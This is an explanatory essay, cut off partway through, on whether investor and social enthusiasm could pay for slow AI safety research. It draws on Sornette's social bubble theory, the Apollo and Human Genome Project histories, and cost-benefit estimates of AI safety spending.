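# Could a social bubble around AI pay for long-term safety research?

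## What a social bubble is

A social bubble is a period of shared enthusiasm in which supporters of a project or technology encourage one another to commit more money and effort than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. The idea grew out of research on financial bubbles, and its proponents cite the race to the Moon and the sequencing of the human genome as examples. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless. Some of it takes many years to prove useful, and researchers have to raise money for it during an investment boom in AI.

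Suppose ten researchers ask for ten years' salaries to develop a mathematical theory of what goes on inside neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI. The theory may fail. If it works, every AI company can use it without paying, and most of the people it protects will never have heard of the researchers. No bank would lend on those terms, and a venture capital fund would have nothing to buy a share of. A government, a rich donor or an AI company with money to spare might pay, but each would need a reason, and excitement is one reason people spend money. The excitement around AI could lead one of them to fund all ten years, if it lasts long enough and reaches the right people.

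### Prices and commitments

Economists have not agreed on one definition of a financial bubble. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, sorted 122 papers by the definition each one used. The most common, by a clear margin, was a price that departs from the present value of the cash that investors can expect from the asset. By this definition, a financial bubble is a temporary rise in prices above what an asset's expected earnings justify. Other papers define a bubble only by the path of the price, a steep climb and then a crash.

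Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write this as P = F + B, where P is the market price, F is the value of the future earnings and B is the remainder. Nobody can observe F. A share in an AI company may look far too expensive and still turn out to be cheap if the company earns what its backers hope. Wang and Chen therefore judge each layer of the AI market separately, such as chipmakers and start-ups, and give no single verdict on all AI assets.

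Didier Sornette, a scholar of financial crashes at ETH Zurich, extended the word "bubble" from finance to any undertaking in which excessive public or political expectations lead to over-enthusiasm and to unreasonable investment and effort (*Nurturing Breakthroughs*, 2007). Prices play no part in the definition. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (Sornette, 2014) gives a milder version, in which enthusiastic supporters reinforce one another until many people endorse the project and those involved commit more than a standard cost-benefit analysis would support. Sornette adds that "bubble" carries no value judgement. This is in tension with the earlier "unreasonable", but it makes the definition more useful because it leaves open whether the enthusiasts are right.

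In the word-of-mouth model that Sornette uses for social influence, reinforcement depends on a number n, which measures how strongly each active person draws in others. While n is below one, an outside push of size S has a total effect of S / (1 − n). The total effect is twice the original push at n = 0.5 and ten times the push at n = 0.9. When n is one or more, a small push can spread through the whole network. A grant or speech that has little effect in one field may therefore start a movement in another.

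A financial bubble can form without people believing in a cause. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) reanalysed an experiment in which groups of six people forecast the price of a laboratory asset. The asset paid a dividend of 3 each period and the interest rate was 5 percent, so anyone could work out that it was worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The experimenters set each price by averaging the six forecasts, adding the dividend and dividing by 1.05. They rewarded people for forecasting that price correctly, which gave each person a reason to guess what the others would forecast. Bubbles formed in five of the six groups. If all six people had forecast 1,000, the highest number allowed, the price would have been about 955, close to their forecast. The paper does not discuss social bubbles, but this looks like a financial bubble without a social one, because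 the feedback came from people's forecasts and nobody was making personal sacrifices for a vision of the future.

FuturICT shows the reverse. European academics planned to build a computer platform that would simulate the world's social and economic systems, and from 2010 they competed for a European Commission grant of about €1 billion over ten years. The project had no shares for anyone to bid up. For *Testing the Social Bubble Hypothesis* (2021), Gisler and Sornette attended its meetings and conducted 31 interviews. Sornette also led one of its research areas, so he was not a detached observer. More than 300 academics had roles in the project, which claimed nearly 2,000 registered supporters. At workshops, people gave their time freely and seemed enthusiastic, and Gisler and Sornette class the group as a social bubble in the making. Individually, participants were less enthusiastic. They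 saw the risks, and those who did not share the core vision stayed because they had found a part of the project that suited their own work. In January 2013 the Commission chose two other projects.

This difference between the group and its members matters to anyone who hopes to fund research through enthusiasm. A group can commit itself while many of its members remain level-headed, and people who joined for the niche may leave when a better one appears.

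A social bubble can also coincide with a financial one. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) reports that the Human Genome Project coincided with a boom in biotechnology shares. The Apollo programme, the subject of *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008), was instead funded by taxes.

### The cost-benefit test

Sornette's yardstick for enthusiasm is a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected, discounted benefits of a project with its costs. In its simplest form:

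**Net value = Σ [ pₜ × Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ ] − C**

Bₜ is the project's benefit in year t, measured in money, and pₜ is the probability of getting that benefit. The discount rate r reduces the value of later benefits, because people generally prefer to have good things sooner. Σ adds up the results for all the relevant years. C is the cost, which is also discounted if the spending is spread over several years. A project passes if its net value is positive, but when money is short, it must also be better than the other uses of that money.

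Each term requires judgement. British officials must follow the UK government's manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, when they propose significant public spending. In the manual, B covers benefits to UK residents. The discount rate, r, is 3.5 percent a year for the first thirty years, so £1,000 in year 5 counts as £842. The rate is somewhat lower after that. Officials must also raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates before calculating, because such estimates have long tended to be too optimistic.

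### Why a project fails the test

If the ten researchers' theory works, most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, including rival companies and the general public. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. An AI company that counts only its own gains in B may get a negative number where society as a whole would get a large positive one. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a pure market spends too little on basic research because private investors cannot be sure of benefiting from it, and Gisler and colleagues build on his argument. Governments have a milder form of the same problem, since a theory that makes AI safer does so in every country, but the British calculation counts only the benefits to Britain.

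If an externality is the only problem, the research is worth its cost but lacks a suitable funder. Taxes or philanthropy could fund it, or the law could require companies to do so. A bubble would be an indirect substitute for these remedies, and the question is whether it would work better or just be easier to get.

Delay reduces the value of a benefit through r. At the British rate, a benefit thirty years away keeps about 36 percent of its value. For an investor who wants 20 percent a year, a benefit only ten years away keeps 16 percent. British officials also stop counting benefits after ten years for most proposals outside building work, although they can agree on a longer period with the Treasury for research whose effects last much longer. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) called for a fresh look at the discount rate itself, to give projects with long-term benefits a fair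 assessment. If delay is the obstacle, the question is whether a boom can leave behind money whose owners are willing to wait. Even with a low discount rate, AI safety research loses much of its benefit if it arrives after the systems it could have made safe.

Some projects involve deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can estimate the necessary probabilities, such as p, with any confidence. Even for ordinary public spending, the UK government concedes that such estimates are "often challenging and subjective". Worse, Sornette suggests that in some kinds of innovation a few enormous successes may dominate so completely that returns have no finite average, so the calculated average never settles down, however many cases one adds. Sornette reads data on the value of new drugs this way because they fit a power law with an exponent near 2/3, and a power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite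 average. But Sornette also reports a sample of about 800 high-value patents that fits a less extreme distribution, so this may hold for some fields and not for others.

Under deep uncertainty the test gives no answer, and people tend to watch one another instead. *Financial bubbles* (2014) argues that this is the best strategy for an investor under serious uncertainty, because the price sums up everyone's decisions and the mood among one's friends is a fair guide to it. The argument is persuasive for prices, which depend on opinions, but much less so for research, because belief can't make a false theorem true. *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding*, an article on a London School of Economics blog, warns that extraordinary promises attract money to large scientific projects, and that funders have very few tools for telling how those projects will turn out. The question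 for such research is therefore whether mutual encouragement leads people to try worthwhile things that calculation would have left untried, and how much effort is wasted in the process.

Deep uncertainty also creates a problem for the definition of a social bubble. If nobody can do a cost-benefit analysis, nobody can show that the supporters have committed more than it would justify, only that they went ahead without one.

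### Research that takes years

Slow safety research is AI safety work whose value takes about five years or more to judge. Much safety work is quicker. For example, a team that tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release knows within weeks whether it has found any.

Interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network's inner workings, is slower. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study that traced some of the steps by which one of its models reached its answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years. Partial understanding already has some uses, but it cannot rule out a hidden fault in the parts of a network that nobody understands.

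The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a mathematical method for predicting how a network will behave, including on inputs too rare to turn up in testing. Its researchers are starting with a collection of small test networks. In January 2026, the largest of these that they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Leading models have many billions. The method has to work on small networks before anyone can find out whether it works on commercial ones.

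The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, backed a programme in 2025 called Safeguarded AI, which aims to provide mathematical guarantees that an AI system stays within stated limits. To prove this, researchers first need a precise model of the part of the world in which the system acts, such as an electricity grid, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

AI systems that do mathematics and write code may well shorten all three efforts, but they help less with finding out whether a method will work on future models. The three efforts fail the cost-benefit test to different degrees. Anthropic can use what it learns in its own products, so it gets part of the benefit. The Alignment Research Center has nothing to sell, faces a long wait, and has no past record from which to estimate its chances.

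### Two routes for the money

A bubble could pay for long-term safety research in two ways. The first is spillover funding, which is safety money that exists because investors are enthusiastic about AI. For example, an early employee of an AI company might give a research charity some shares that have multiplied in value, or a company that can raise capital easily might enlarge its safety team. The investors who pushed up the share price don't need to care about safety or know that the charity exists. Similarly, the Human Genome Project's budget also covered studies of the ethical and legal questions that genetics raised.

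Safety enthusiasm is the enthusiasm for safety work that its supporters reinforce in one another, as distinct from enthusiasm for AI. Researchers turn down better-paid jobs because people they admire have done so, and donors persuade other donors. If this went far enough, it would be its own social bubble, though a small one compared with the AI boom.

Spillover funding and enthusiasm for safety research can collapse for different reasons. A fall in AI shares shrinks spillover funding even if every donor still believes in the research. Enthusiasm could survive that fall and collapse later, for example because a celebrated method disappoints. One person may supply both, and a committed donor whose wealth consists of AI shares can still believe in the research after losing the money to fund it.

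People disagree about whether a bubble is a good way to pay for safety research. Gisler and Sornette see bubbles as the way societies pay for uncertain work in innovation generally, and on that view safety researchers should want a share of one. A second view is that safety spending already passes a cost-benefit test, so its supporters don't need a bubble. The most hostile view is that enthusiasm for AI works against safety, even if it also pays for some safety research. The disagreement is about whether the AI boom is a social bubble at all, where safety money comes from, what happens to slow research when enthusiasm fades, and whether any funding arrangement could outlast that enthusiasm.

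## Bubbles as a way to pay for uncertain work

A finance ministry that turns down a hundred speculative research projects, one at a time, because each will probably fail may be right about ninety-nine and still lose more by missing the hundredth than it saved on the rest. Sornette thinks whole societies behave like this most of the time, and try large numbers of unlikely ideas only when shared enthusiasm has made them careless of the risk. In his view, most of the money is then wasted, but a few of the ideas lead to something new and valuable. He calls bubbles a "necessary evil" and expects stagnation without them.

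This argument can work even if the enthusiasts are wrong about their own project. It requires that the rare successes be worth more than all the waste, and that no calmer method could have found them. The second condition is much harder to establish than the first.

Morck (2021), an economist at the University of Alberta, reaches a similar conclusion from the externality described earlier. Society's return on corporate research is several times the company's own, so companies do too little of it, and a mania that floods a new technology with capital could partly make up the shortfall. Many investors would lose money in the crash, but an economy that tolerates manias might still do better in the long run than one that prevents them. However, investors in a mania fund whatever excites them, and there is no reason to expect that to be AI safety research, or whichever research has the largest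 benefits that investors aren't paid for.

### How enthusiasm becomes money

In Gisler and Sornette's account, a project like Apollo starts with a small group of people who badly want something and try to persuade others. Eventually they win over somebody powerful, which makes support less risky for everyone else. A politician who might look foolish backing a strange idea alone risks very little by backing it after the president has. From then on, people can join by imitation, without working through the arguments themselves.

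As supporters multiply, they think more about what they might gain and less about what might go wrong. Gisler and Sornette believe they add to earlier theories of bubbles by stressing this fall in collective risk aversion. The gains need not be financial. Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, said in 2007 that people explore space for "real reasons", such as curiosity, rivalry and the wish to leave a legacy, and that these differ from the reasons that would satisfy a cost-benefit analysis.

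Money follows, and spending it attracts more supporters. Contracts, new buildings and crowded laboratories make the project look likely to happen, so more people join and more money comes in. This eventually stops because costs mount, results come late or the project reaches its goal, and people who joined because others did can leave when others do. Society keeps whatever the project built or discovered while the money lasted.

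### Apollo

In 1958 Wernher von Braun, a rocket engineer who had built missiles for Nazi Germany and then for the US Army, announced a plan to reach the Moon within a decade. President Eisenhower had mixed feelings about sending people into space. John F. Kennedy, who succeeded him in January 1961, knew little about the technology and disliked the price.

Kennedy changed his mind after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs, both in April 1961. He asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to look into options in space. Johnson consulted von Braun, who was confident that the Soviets had no rocket that could take a crew to the Moon. Johnson then began persuading political and business leaders. The labour secretary, Arthur Goldberg, doubted that a Moon programme would stimulate the economy as Kennedy hoped. On 25 May, Kennedy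 asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. By 20 July, with hardly a dissenting vote, Congress had authorised a space budget 60 percent higher than the one Eisenhower had requested in January.

At its peak, Apollo employed 400,000 people and drew on some 20,000 companies. Some people took extraordinary risks. In the years before Apollo, John Stapp studied how sudden braking affects the body, and he rode a rocket sled to a stop that subjected him to forty times the force of gravity. His experiments broke several of his bones and permanently damaged his eyesight. In 1965 the astronaut Virgil Grissom told NASA's administrator, James Webb, "The conquest of space is worth the risk of life." The companies were more careful, and most contractors kept their other business so that they would not depend too heavily on space.

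Support for Apollo wavered early. In July 1963 the *New York Times* reported that the lunar programme was in crisis, after a study put the odds of a landing within the decade at about one in ten. Scientists in other fields feared for their own budgets. That September, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the Americans and the Soviets go to the Moon together. After Kennedy was assassinated in November, Johnson and Webb defended Apollo as his wish. In 1964 polls, 64 to 69 percent of the public favoured landing an American on the Moon.

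Gisler and Sornette compiled the budgets from NASA's chronology of the programme. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | NASA | Apollo | Apollo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | – | – |
| 1962 | 1,672 | 160 | 10% |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 617 | 17% |
| 1964 | 3,975 | 2,273 | 57% |
| 1965 | 4,271 | 2,615 | 61% |
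| 1966 | 4,512 | 2,967 | 66% |
| 1967 | 4,175 | 2,916 | 70% |
| 1968 | 3,971 | 2,556 | 64% |
| 1969 | 3,194 | 2,025 | 63% |
| 1970 | 3,114 | 1,686 | 54% |
| 1971 | 2,555 | 914 | 36% |
| 1972 | 2,508 | 601 | 24% |

Between 1963 and 1964, Apollo's budget more than tripled, while NASA's total budget rose by only 8 percent. On these figures, most of Apollo's increase came from the rest of NASA's budget. A bubble can bring new money into a field, but it can also take money from neighbouring work that attracts less excitement.

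None of this money was secure. Johnson later wrote that no Congress had bound its successors to pay for Apollo, though people often called it a national commitment: "The program had to be justified and money appropriated year after year." At the end of 1966, a White House survey found that congressional leaders wanted to keep Apollo on track and save money on whatever came after it. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed Grissom and two other astronauts. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and its hatch might not open in an emergency. Senators held hearings, and Webb's frank response restored some confidence in NASA. But the Vietnam War was increasing the budget deficit, and Apollo's appropriation fell by 12 percent the following year.

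By the fiscal year that ended just before the landing, the appropriation was almost a third below its peak. That drop alone doesn't prove that enthusiasm was fading, since any project with a fixed goal spends most while it is building the equipment. Opinion polls are better evidence. The share of Americans who wanted to cut the space budget rose from a third in the summer of 1965 to 40 percent three and a half years later.

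An estimated 600 million people, a fifth of the world's population, followed the first Moon landing in July 1969. When a second crew landed four months later, one Tennessee resident dismissed it as "old hat". A majority already opposed sending people to Mars, and by 1973 only foreign aid had less public support than space exploration. NASA cancelled three planned missions and made its last landing in 1972. The change of mood also hurt slower science. Much of the radio astronomy that the Defense Department had supported for years collapsed.

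Gisler and Sornette credit Apollo with innumerable innovations, many of them at a cost out of proportion to the return, and think the program may still prove justified in the long run. Their more useful finding for anyone hoping to fund slow research is that Congress supported the Moon landing, but not space exploration in general.

### The Human Genome Project

Unlike Apollo, the Human Genome Project attracted private investors, and Gisler and colleagues argue that a bubble brought them there.

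In June 1986 the biologist Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate, estimated that reading the whole human genome would cost $3 billion, or a dollar for each of its about three billion pairs of chemical "letters". The figure caused an uproar, and younger scientists feared that the project would use up the money for their grants. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years. This also came to $3 billion, although the committee had counted quite different things.

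Gilbert then tried to do the job privately through Genome Corporation, which was to sequence the genome for about $300 million and charge for access to the data. He spent 1987 and part of 1988 looking for investors and didn't find enough. Wall Street had cooled on biotechnology, the stock market crashed in October 1987, and few investors wanted to compete with a government project that might give the same data away.

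The government project officially began in October 1990, under the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, led the NIH's part. He knew that Congress would not wait fifteen years for results, so he pushed first for maps of the chromosomes, which he expected within five years.

By 1992 venture capitalists were seeking out genome scientists. The biologist Craig Venter left the NIH that year with an offer of $70 million to set up a research institute. A sister company sold the drug company SmithKline Beecham early access to the institute's data for $125 million. In 1993 private funding for genome research in the United States roughly matched funding from government and nonprofits.

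In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, Celera Genomics, would sequence the entire human genome in three years for $300 million. He planned to shred the genome into small fragments and have a computer reassemble them by their overlapping ends. The NIH had earlier refused to fund this approach, expecting it to fail. Leaders of the public project now worried that Congress would stop funding it. That September they moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the spring of 2001. The two sides disparaged each other in the press until an official brokered a truce, and they announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished an essentially complete sequence in April 2003.

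Gisler and colleagues conclude that private competition shortened the public project and reduced its cost to the government. They suggest that governments can use social bubbles to draw private money into long-term work that investors would otherwise avoid. But they also describe the government as "lucky" to have profited from this bubble, which makes it weak support for such a policy.

The project did finish two years early, but the saving is harder to find. In the budget table that Gisler and colleagues reproduce, federal spending rises every year from $304 million in 1998 to $437 million in 2003, and the table's total is $3.8 billion. Prices had risen since 1986, and the project might have cost even more without Celera, but there is no sign in the table that private money replaced public money.

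Gisler and colleagues also consider the objection that there was no bubble, and that people may have been acting on rational expectations, the best forecasts the evidence allowed. They reply that the promised medical advances did not arrive, and that experts now expected to need decades to exploit the genome. Sornette had already argued that the promises were plainly oversold, because knowing the letters of a text is little use to someone who can't read the language. But both judgements came after the event, and a sensible bet can still lose. This bet had also partly succeeded by 2010, when a start-up was preparing to offer a complete human sequence for $5,000. Showing that investors were too optimistic would require knowing what they believed in the 1990s and what evidence they had for it.

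### Testing for a bubble in prices

Gisler and colleagues had a more precise test for the financial side. An investment that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. In a bubble, according to Sornette's group, the growth rate itself increases, because each rise in price attracts buyers who push the price up faster. *Financial bubbles* illustrates this with a population that grows by 2 percent a year and takes 34.7 years to double. If the growth rate doubles each time the population does, the next doubling takes 17.3 years and the one after that 8.7. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 69.3 years. Nothing real can grow like that, so the process has to break down before then.

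The test checks whether prices follow this kind of curve:

**ln P(t) = A + B |t − t꜀|^α + C |t − t꜀|^α cos(ω ln |t − t꜀| + φ) + ε(t)**

P(t) is the price at time t. The formula uses its logarithm, ln P, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and accelerating growth as a line that bends upwards. The bubble should end at date t꜀, so |t − t꜀| is the time remaining. In a rising bubble, B is negative and α is between 0 and 1, which makes the line steeper as the end approaches. For example, with B = −1 and α = 0.5, the second term goes from −2 with four months left to −1 with one month left, then to 0 at the end, so it rises as much in the last month as in the previous three.

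The cosine term adds oscillations that speed up as the end approaches. Sornette and his co-author Peter Cauwels attribute them partly to competition between investors who follow trends and investors who buy what looks cheap and sell what looks expensive. C sets the size of the oscillations, ω their rhythm and φ their starting point. A is the level the curve reaches at the end, and ε(t) is what the curve does not explain.

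An American index of biotechnology shares almost quadrupled between 1998 and early March 2000, following the predicted curve. The Nasdaq index, which was full of internet companies, also followed that curve. To separate the two booms, Gisler and colleagues divided the biotechnology index by the Nasdaq. The ratio stayed roughly flat until the end of November 1999, then rose sharply until 7 March 2000, when the crash began. Biotechnology therefore had its own boom for about fourteen weeks, near the end of a public project that had been running for more than nine years. Private money had matched public money long before that boom. The biotechnology index also passed its old peak within a year of the crash, which suggests that the peak was not pure excess.

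Gisler and colleagues fitted the curve after they knew when the peak had come, and a formula with seven adjustable numbers can fit many price histories. Sornette (2014), in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)*, acknowledges the general danger of testing a method on past events. In 2009 his group began recording dated forecasts that outsiders could authenticate and revealing them only after the event. Sornette and a colleague had warned publicly in June 2005 that the American housing market would turn by mid-2006, and it did, so the method may have some value for spotting financial bubbles. But a share price doesn't measure how much money reached laboratories or whether scientists did anything useful with it.

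### A Manhattan Project for nuclear waste

Sornette (2015), in *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research*, proposed an effort at least as large as Apollo to solve the safety problem of nuclear waste. Some of this waste stays radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas human societies rarely go more than a few decades without a major conflict. Closing every nuclear power station would not remove the waste that already exists. Sornette wanted scientists to learn to destroy it, for example by bombarding it with neutrons so that long-lived elements decay quickly. In principle, this could cut the half-life of plutonium from 24,000 years to a day. The programme would also develop safer reactors, because Sornette and two colleagues had estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years.

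This has a lot in common with slow AI safety research. An accident would harm people who had no say, the research would take years and might fail, and a better-paid industry, in this case finance, was attracting many of the best students.

Sornette asked the main nuclear powers to spend about 1 percent of GDP a year on the research for a decade. The American share would have been around $150 billion a year, roughly a hundred times what the Department of Energy had been spending on nuclear technology. Sornette puts the cost of the whole Apollo programme at $110 billion in 2010 dollars, less than one year of that share. Apollo took less than 0.4 percent of GDP even in 1966, its most expensive year.

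The paper never uses the word "bubble", even for its own plan, although it is by the main theorist of social bubbles. The closest it comes is to mention "self-fulfilling anticipations" in a passage about giving young people a message of hope. The rest of the argument is conventional: the danger is enormous, a solution is possible, and the cost is small compared with the 2008 bank bailouts. Governments would provide most of the money and make nuclear science better paid. This is closer to a cost-benefit argument than to the theory that such arguments hold societies back.

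None of the large nuclear powers has since spent close to 1 percent of GDP a year on nuclear research. One unsuccessful proposal is weak evidence against a theory, but it points to a gap in Sornette's work, which describes how enthusiasm spreads once it exists. Apart from advising people to look for receptive networks, the work offers little guidance on how to create that enthusiasm.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

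The technology investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber take the argument further in their 2024 book *Boom* (Stripe Press), where they find the dynamics of financial bubbles in projects from the Manhattan Project and Apollo to Bitcoin. Huber wrote part of a doctoral thesis on the social bubble hypothesis in the group that developed it, so their work is not independent of Sornette's. They add a distinction between good and bad bubbles, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson discusses in *The Benefits of Bubbles* (Stratechery).

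In a mean-reversion bubble, such as the one in American subprime mortgages in the 2000s, investors bet on small differences in something familiar. In an inflection bubble, they bet that the future will be very different from the past. Early investors in Amazon, for example, were paying for a shop with unlimited shelf space and recommendations tailored to each customer, rather than a slightly better bookshop.

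Hobart and Huber value inflection bubbles because they coordinate people. In the 1990s, internet providers made it more sensible to open online shops. The shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising, those businesses paid for free content, and the content gave people a reason to buy internet access. Each investment would have looked foolish without the others. Similar coordination could help long-term safety research, although Hobart and Huber are hostile to the AI safety movement. A student is more likely to spend five years on a difficult method if other people are creating the tools, journals and jobs that would make the training worthwhile.

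An older version of the theory is about physical assets. The economist Carlota Perez divides technological revolutions into an installation phase, when speculators pay for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs, and a deployment phase after the crash, when everyone else uses it cheaply. Telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre in the 1990s and went bankrupt, but the internet still ran on their cables. The venture capitalist William Janeway sees speculation as the last stage of a process that begins with discovery, and gives the state a specific role in making innovation possible. Neither theory implies that the investors will get their money back.

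During the radio boom of the 1920s, shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Investors were right that radio would change the world, but those who bought at the top and sold in 1932 lost 97 percent of their money. Anyone who financed research with such shares would have had to sell them before the price collapsed.

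The damage can also spread beyond the investors. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15 and 25 percent of a year's GDP. The whole Apollo program cost about 3 percent of America's 1966 GDP. If a bubble ends in a banking crisis, the research it paid for would have to be extraordinarily valuable to make up for the loss.

### How good is the evidence?

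Sornette's original list of bubbles consisted of British railways in the 1840s, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, Dolly the cloned sheep and the internet boom. Not all of these were successes, since the medical hopes for cloning had largely faded by 2006. *Bubbles Everywhere in Human Affairs*, by Gisler and Sornette, also discusses the Dutch tulip mania. But every case was famous. Many other enthusiastic groups must have wasted ten years and been forgotten, and nobody knows how many. FuturICT is an exception because Gisler and Sornette were following it before anyone knew the outcome, and it lost its bid for funding. Hobart and Huber's *Boom* has a more obvious bias. *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review in The New Atlantis, criticizes them for saying little about the tulip mania or Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned to fraud when its technology didn't work.

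The case studies also lack a comparison group of similar projects without bubbles, so we can't tell from them whether bubbles help. Goldfarb and Kirsch study both bubbles and non-bubbles in the history of technology, but they focus more on markets than on research funding. The genome story allows a rough comparison, because Gilbert failed to raise money in 1987 for much the same plan that attracted investors to Venter in 1992. Greater enthusiasm probably explains part of the difference, but sequencing methods had also improved by then, and the public project had made the whole field look less risky.

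The transistor counts against the claim that people take such chances only during bubbles. It came out of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. In an interview with the podcast host Patrick McKenzie, Hobart explains that AT&T had steady profits and a tacit understanding with the government that it wouldn't make too much money, so it could afford to gather clever people and let them work on what interested them. Hobart presents the great corporate laboratories as part of the same "totally wild, irresponsible optimism". A simpler explanation is that AT&T was rich, safe from competitors and in no hurry. Slow safety research could do very well under those conditions without a bubble.

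A looser definition avoids such counterexamples but makes the theory harder to refute. Its defenders can count a success as one of the rare successes that bubbles produce, dismiss a failure as expected waste, and say that disappointing returns may improve later. Gisler and Sornette call the enthusiasm for Apollo excessive partly because it faded soon after the landing, but by that standard every enthusiasm that ends was a bubble. Their definition also depends on people having spent more than was justified, yet they never calculate what level of spending on Apollo would have been justified. In a mostly sympathetic *Book review*, Bayesian Investor calls the thesis of *Boom* "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber have redefined "bubble" in ways that help to make it true.

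By 2014 Sornette was claiming only that major projects "often" proceed through social bubbles. The evidence supports this. Apollo and the genome project both grew through enthusiasm that spread from person to person, and without it neither would probably have received as much money as quickly. But if bubbles are only one of several ways to pay for uncertain work, safety researchers have no reason to prefer them to a funder willing to wait for results, and the argument for bubbles is strongest when no such funder exists.

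### What safety research could copy

Apollo had a goal that anyone could picture, and a television audience could tell when the astronauts had reached it. Success in AI safety is mostly invisible, because it consists of accidents that don't happen. The smaller goals are clearer. Amodei's "MRI for AI" is at least an image that people can grasp, and the Alignment Research Center can count the parameters of the largest network it understands, although it would be hard to get the public excited about a count of 32.

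Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline helped organise the work, though critics complained that the rush made it much more expensive. Safety research also has a deadline, since it needs to be ready before the systems that require it. But AI companies largely control that deadline, and it keeps moving. If researchers raise money by promising a solution by a certain year, they may look like failures that year even if their work is going well. Slow research is especially vulnerable because its early results may be impossible to judge.

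The third advantage was having a rival. Fear of the Soviet Union helped win over Kennedy and Congress, and competition from Celera led the public genome project to rewrite its schedule within months. AI companies and countries have many rivals, but they mostly compete to build more capable systems. A company that falls behind on safety suffers nothing comparable to losing the race to the Moon unless customers, regulators or the public penalize it. Researchers could still compete over methods, as Venter did with the public project, if a shared test showed whose method worked better.

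Watson's chromosome maps may be a better model for safety researchers than Kennedy's speech. Congress could see results within a few years, and the maps were useful before the full sequence was finished. Safety researchers could offer similar intermediate results, such as a tool that reliably finds one kind of fault in a network. They would also need to avoid promising that the work will one day be finished, because every new generation of AI systems will need its own safety work. NASA made the Moon landing its goal, and once Americans had walked there, it struggled to explain why anyone should go back.

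## The cost-benefit case for AI safety spending

Some economists and philosophers argue that AI safety research passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if you count everyone who would benefit, so its supporters don't need a bubble to fund it. Governments use the same kind of test for crash barriers, which they build without any public excitement. Officials estimate how many lives the barriers will save, put a value on those lives and compare it with the barriers' cost.

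### What a small cut in risk is worth

American officials compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risks that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $14.2 million. That is the 2025 figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs.

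Suppose that a $5 billion programme would lower the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points for each of about 340 million Americans. The benefit is:

**0.001 × 340 million × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion**

An AI company worth $1 trillion that counts only its own survival would value the same cut in risk at 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the benefit comes in ten years and the company's investors want a 15 percent annual return, that falls to about $0.25 billion. The company would therefore value the programme at a twentieth of its cost, while the country would value it at almost a thousand times its cost.

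A real company would also count benefits other than the reduced danger to its business. Reliable products sell better, courts may make the company pay for harm to others, and its owners and staff value their own survival. But for the programme to pay for itself, these other benefits would have to be worth about nineteen times as much as the reduced danger to the business.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is only an assumption, but the programme could achieve far less and still be worthwhile for the country. Ignoring any delay, it breaks even for the country if it lowers the risk by about one in a million. To break even for the company, it would have to lower the risk by half a percentage point, almost 5,000 times as much.

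### How much should a country spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, this might justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That range is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

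To allow for spending that works less well, Jones models one typical person, who divides an income y between consumption c and safety x:

**Maximise u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V, with c + x = y**

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as safety spending rises. V is the value of the life the person will lead if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should move money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition to get:

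**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and the person consumes $56,000 a year, v is about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the person should spend about 1.8 percent of their income on safety.

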